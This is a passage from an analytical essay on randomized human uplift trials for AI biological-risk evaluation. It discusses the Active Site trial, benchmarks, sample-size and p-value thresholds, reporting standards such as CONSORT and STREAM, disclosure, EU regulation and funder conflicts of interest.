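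The benchmarks are the weak part of this plan. If a generation of models lasts less than four months, a six-month cycle will leave some releases without their own trial. Models already outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, so researchers may learn little about the next model from an even higher score. A single trial also provides only one comparison between benchmark scores and human performance, and the two differed widely in the Active Site trial. Researchers would need several trials before they could trust benchmarks for releases that had no trial.

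Even a fast trial measures only how well people use AI now. One of Paskov's interviewees said safety decisions often depend on how well people will use the model after several years of practice. Longer training and better tools can bring participants closer to that level, but estimating how much users will improve requires forecasting as well as a trial.

### Attackers who do not volunteer

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they test students, professionals or their own staff. McCaslin and colleagues warn that results from these substitutes can mislead. Employees of an AI company may have more technical skill than most attackers, people with security clearances may know more about the subject, and volunteers may be less determined. McCaslin and colleagues suggest milestone bonuses to motivate volunteers, though these also give control participants a reason to cheat.

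An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI. AI does nothing for 98% of people but raises the chance to 51% for the other 2%, who have the right mix of skills. The overall success rate rises from 1% to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each arm to detect that rise with 80% power. If researchers could identify the 2% in advance and recruit only them, about a dozen in each arm would be enough.

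The best response is therefore to recruit people who resemble the attacker in the safety claim, but nobody knows which traits matter most. Hong and colleagues tested whether nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or experience with language models changed how much AI helped with cell culture. They found no clear sign that any of them did (p-values from 0.12 to 0.90). With only 153 participants, the result is weak evidence that these traits don't matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that detecting such a difference in how much AI helps takes about four times the sample needed to detect the main effect.

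A trial with novices also cannot settle a claim about specialists. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials in which teams of experts attempt novel designs, and expects these to be much harder to run. Experts are scarcer than students, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. The work would also need closer supervision, because the participants might discover something dangerous.

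### Routes the trial did not test

A trial has to restrict its participants to a few of the many methods an attacker could choose. The Active Site trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants never combined the separate tasks into one procedure. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

Some restrictions come from safety and cost. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a harmless substitute may behave differently from the real agent. A laboratory may also be able to afford equipment for only one of several workable techniques. Tasks on paper give participants more freedom, but many of the practitioners McCaslin's team interviewed doubted that such tasks resemble a real attack.

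No trial can remove this limit. Finding that AI gives substantial help on one route is enough to show a danger, but finding no help there doesn't rule out danger on other routes. Researchers can learn more from a trial by testing steps that several routes share. If AI doesn't help with a skill that every route requires, that skill remains an obstacle on all of them.

Righetti argues more broadly that the Active Site result is informative about many other threats, because models' benchmark scores are correlated across subjects. But this correlation concerns what models know. People might still get much more help with computer code than with cell culture, because they can run code at once and see whether it works.

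### Details that nobody should publish

Readers often cannot tell what happened in a developer's trial. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that developers may not even disclose in model reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Developers can have good reasons for secrecy, but session length, participants' education and pay, and the tools in the control arm are nearly always safe to publish because they would rarely help an attacker.

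Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives a narrower list of what to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, attack techniques that would help malicious users, and test questions that might leak into a model's training data. It also says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk. Evaluators therefore need to share the most about the most dangerous systems, which are also the ones where they need to withhold the most.

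McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to satisfy both demands. The developer removes the sensitive details from its report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. With a sealed registration, the same body can also check that the plan came first. Outsiders still have to trust the independent body, but that takes less faith than trusting the developer.

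Withholding information is harder to justify for commercial reasons than for safety, because secrecy can protect a company's income without making anyone safer. If the developer alone decides what counts as hazardous, it can also label an embarrassing result hazardous. One interviewee recommended an advisory board that includes scientists and security specialists, which would make such mislabeling harder.

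### Time, money and staff

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is not unusually high for AI testing. Righetti compares it with two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but it stops being useful once models score near the maximum, which can happen within months.

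Righetti thinks finding staff is a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who can organize a laboratory, an ethics application and 153 participants at the same time. Righetti helped run the trial and hopes Active Site will expand, so some caution is warranted about Righetti's enthusiasm for more trials, but not about the account of what made this one difficult.

The essay also says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, because most costs are fixed. That is true if people in the AI arm are just given more models to choose from, but a trial that compares two models with each other needs another arm of about the same size.

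Paskov's interviewees suggested some cheaper methods. Researchers can test a study on AI agents first, which may expose confusing instructions or an unintended shortcut but can't show how people will behave. Companies also often release products in stages, and choosing at random which users get a product first turns the release into a randomized trial at little extra cost. If the company instead starts with one country or with paying customers, the groups will differ in other ways too. Staged releases suit questions about persuasion or emotional reliance, but nobody should use them to measure how much AI helps with weapons.

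Poor coordination also wastes money. In 2012, Uganda's government suspended pilots of mobile-phone health services because so many projects were scattered and overlapping. The Center for Global Development cites this episode in proposing two registries, one for failed pilots and one where teams post results before they write a paper. The second would make results available sooner, but it would include results from trials still under way. Medical trialists usually show such results only to an independent committee, because staff and participants who know which arm is ahead may behave differently.

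Developers can also reduce the problem of slow evidence by building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Righetti notes that the filters against weapons-related questions probably took months to build. A company that has safeguards ready, and has decided which result would trigger them, can respond as soon as a trial ends.

### Borrowing medicine's documents

The quickest way to improve AI trials is to use the documents medicine already has. SPIRIT covers what a trial's plan should include, and CONSORT covers what its report should include. An addendum to ICH E9, the drug regulators' statistical guideline, sets out the estimand framework. Hong and colleagues used an estimand and state that their study satisfies the 2025 version of CONSORT. McCaslin and colleagues refer researchers to CONSORT, SPIRIT and ICH E9 because AI evaluation has no standards for human uplift studies.

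The estimand framework transfers best of these documents because it requires researchers to decide in advance how to treat events that complicate a result. Suppose a model starts refusing some participants' questions halfway through a trial. The team can count those participants' results as they stand, which estimates the effect of the product with its filters. Or it can estimate how they would have done without the refusals, which is closer to what an attacker who evades the filters could achieve. Both estimates are reasonable, but they support different safety claims.

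The general checklists have no items about an AI system's version or its users' skill. Two extensions from 2020, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, cover some of this. SPIRIT-AI, for instance, includes items on the system's intended use, its input data, how people interact with it and the plan for updates. *Principles and Guidelines* objects that both extensions assume a medical setting, a treatment that does not change and an established regulator. Ko and colleagues want a new extension for generative AI to fill CONSORT-AI's gaps, which include how users access the model, system prompts and temperature. Two newer medical checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, were written for such models, but neither is specifically for randomized trials.

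A reporting checklist also cannot fix a bad study design. A team that tests eight people for an hour can fully comply by disclosing those facts.

### What STREAM covers

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, comes from AI safety rather than medicine. Its 28 scored criteria all concern benchmarks, so a developer could score perfectly without reporting a human uplift study. An appendix does give preliminary advice on reporting such studies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes the first version of STREAM as focused on chemical and biological benchmarks, while *Principles and Guidelines* says that STREAM explicitly excludes randomized trials with people.

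The appendix asks researchers to explain how they chose the task, whom they recruited, how they prevented cheating, and what training and models the AI arm received. McCaslin and colleagues based it on interviews with practitioners and acknowledge that it does not cover everything a report may need.

Some of the scored criteria would also improve trials with people, because they cover how developers get from a result to a decision, which CONSORT barely addresses. Developers must say what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this in advance. They must also say how long they had to interpret the results before release and describe any notable disagreement among staff. Readers of a trial with reassuring results would learn a lot if they knew, for instance, that the team had two days to consider them and that three of its eight members objected.

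### The price of a 0.005 threshold

*Principles and Guidelines* goes further than the reporting standards. Its 33 guidelines cover the design, analysis and publication of a trial, and include a template for stating results that would rule out many loose claims about "uplift". For the Active Site trial, the template gives a sentence like this: among novices in a Massachusetts laboratory, access to mid-2025 language models changed the completion rate for three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. The template also calls for a confidence interval and a warning that any wider claim needs more evidence.

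The most contentious guideline sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect. The reasoning is that early false positives could mislead a young field for years. A stricter threshold requires more participants, and for a two-sided test the number needed is proportional to:

(z for the threshold + z for the power)²

The number of people a study needs is proportional to the square of the sum of two z-values, which are points on the bell curve set by the significance threshold and the power. With 80% power, the sum is 1.96 + 0.84 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 + 0.84 for 0.005. The squares are about 7.8 and 13.3, so a study needs 70% more people at the stricter threshold. With 90% power, it needs 59% more. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available.

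| True effect (standard deviations) | Power | People per arm at 0.05 | People per arm at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 99 | 167 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 132 | 209 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 175 | 296 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 234 | 372 |

The median study in Paskov's interviews had 110 participants in total. With half in each arm and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, such a study would have 55% power at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and 24% at the stricter threshold of 0.005. At the stricter threshold, about three-quarters of such studies would miss the effect.

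*Principles and Guidelines* applies its p < 0.005 threshold to claims that an effect exists, so it only partly conflicts with the advice of Vaccaro and colleagues, who want safety studies to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. The guidelines allow looser thresholds for replications and very large registered studies, and recommend words such as "suggestive" over a simple pass or fail. For claims that an effect is small, they recommend equivalence tests. A developer could therefore require p < 0.005 before advertising that its tutor improves grades, and use an equivalence margin before declaring that its model gives little help with weapons. But developers might apply the strict threshold to both claims and treat a p-value of 0.01 for harm as a sign of safety.

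The two sides also disagree about openness. *Principles and Guidelines* ranks studies by how far outsiders can verify them. The first level is disclosing what the team did, the second is sharing data and materials, and the third is independent verification, which builds on the first two. Researchers can rarely share the chat transcripts or grading guide from a trial about weapons, so such a trial may never get past the first level. McCaslin's independent statement would let it be verified without public sharing, which is the better rule for hazardous work.

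The guidelines have not been tested as a set, and the paper recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or inform policy. It also rejects a shorter version for small teams because a strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. That reasoning is logically sound, but a team that cannot meet all 33 requirements may stop trying to meet the five or six that matter most to its claim.

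### Shared tasks and guaranteed versions

Because no single research team can solve some of these problems, Paskov's interviewees proposed a shared library of tasks that several organizations would contribute to. Experts would judge in advance how well each task represents the real danger, and researchers would record what they expected each result to imply. Trials that used the same tasks would be easier to compare, and new teams would not have to repeat the pilot studies.

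If tasks from a task library leak into a model's training data, the model will help participants more with those tasks than with unfamiliar ones, and the trial will overstate the danger. Whoever runs the library would have to restrict access and replace the tasks regularly, which would make comparisons between years less exact.

The interviewees also want developers to guarantee that a model will stay the same throughout a study and to label every version of the model and its settings. Researchers could use the frozen version through a secure system, so the developer would not have to release it publicly. Another proposal is a standard control condition for each common setting, such as an office worker's usual software. Someone would need to update the control condition as that software changed and keep an older version for comparison.

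These proposals overlap partly because the same people wrote several of them. Hong worked on both the Active Site trial and the interviews, and Righetti worked on both the trial and STREAM. Their experience is valuable because so few trials have been completed in this field, but the agreement among these papers is not fully independent.

### Who makes researchers follow the rules?

In medicine, a trial has to get past several organizations, each of which can withhold something the researchers need.

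| Organization | What it can refuse in medicine | Its hold over AI trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Permission to enrol patients | Strong at universities, weaker inside companies |
| Journal | Publication | Weak, because developers publish their own reports |
| Regulator | Permission to sell the product | Depends on the country, and none of the rules below specifically demands a trial |

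Ethics committees protect participants, and one approved the Active Site protocol and every amendment to it. In the United States, federal rules generally require this review only when the government funds the research or the FDA regulates the product, so a company testing its own chatbot may not need it. Under those rules, committees also should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. This excludes the main hazard of publishing a trial on biological weapons, and Hong's team had a separate advisory board assess it.

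Journals have often failed to enforce their rules even in medicine, as the COMPare project found. They have even less influence over a developer that announces its results in a system card. Drug regulators are much more powerful, because a company that wants to sell a drug must give them its data and answer their questions.

The European Union comes closest to having such a regulator for AI. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice or in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to demand information, access models or recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

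The code does not oblige anyone to run a trial with people. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of each risk they identify, and human uplift studies are one example, alongside benchmarks and red teaming. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market but lets developers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. One expensive trial could therefore serve several similar models, but a developer could also rely on an old reassuring result for too long.

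The code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if its model is already proven as safe as another, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a great deal for human trials, because few teams know how to run them. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter also warned that the Commission's AI Office needed many more staff, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

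American rules are less demanding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their safety evaluations but do not specify which kind to run.

An outside auditor with access to a company's records could count every trial the company started, compare each one with its plan, and report how many were never published, which readers of published papers cannot do. Requiring developers to publicly register every trial before it began would achieve the same result more cheaply.

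Funders could now make registration and a deadline for publishing the results conditions of every grant. The Center for Global Development estimates that about one in five economics trials registered in 2026 involves AI, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. One funder, Anthropic, has committed $200 million to large trials, though not all of them will concern AI.

### Developers who pay for studies of their own models

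The same $200 million illustrates a conflict of interest, because a developer that pays for research on AI has a commercial stake in the findings. McCaslin and colleagues note that tobacco companies funded favourable scientists for decades, and that Merck hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Outside scrutiny reduces the problem but does not remove it, since Merck did this under a regulator with far more power than any AI authority has.

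Funding alone is a poor guide to whether a trial is trustworthy. In medicine, most comparisons found no significant link between industry funding and outcome switching, although they covered only published trials. It matters more who controls the design, the data and the decision to publish. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state who controlled each of these and to disclose in-kind support as well as money. Free access to a model counts as in-kind support. For trials of dangerous capabilities, it may matter more than a grant, because only the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

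The funders of the Active Site trial had no authority over its design, but two of them, including the developers' industry body, had seats on the board that authorized publication. The results reassured developers, so the trial was not a strong test of whether the board would authorize publication of unfavorable ones. A safer arrangement would let funders point out hazards in a draft but leave the decision to publish to people with no stake in the result.

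Righetti suggests that developers pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish researchers for an unwelcome finding about its model. It protects researchers less when a finding would hurt the whole industry, for example by showing that every leading model gives novices substantial help. A government institute does not depend on the companies for money, but it still needs access to their models.

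One of Paskov's interviewees recommended contracts that guarantee the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that such terms depend on bargaining power, and a small group that needs a developer's unreleased model has very little. Regulation could strengthen the researchers' position. Under the European code, developers are supposed to give independent evaluators adequate access, including to the versions with the fewest safety measures. A team that could get the model this way would not have to give up control of its results in return.
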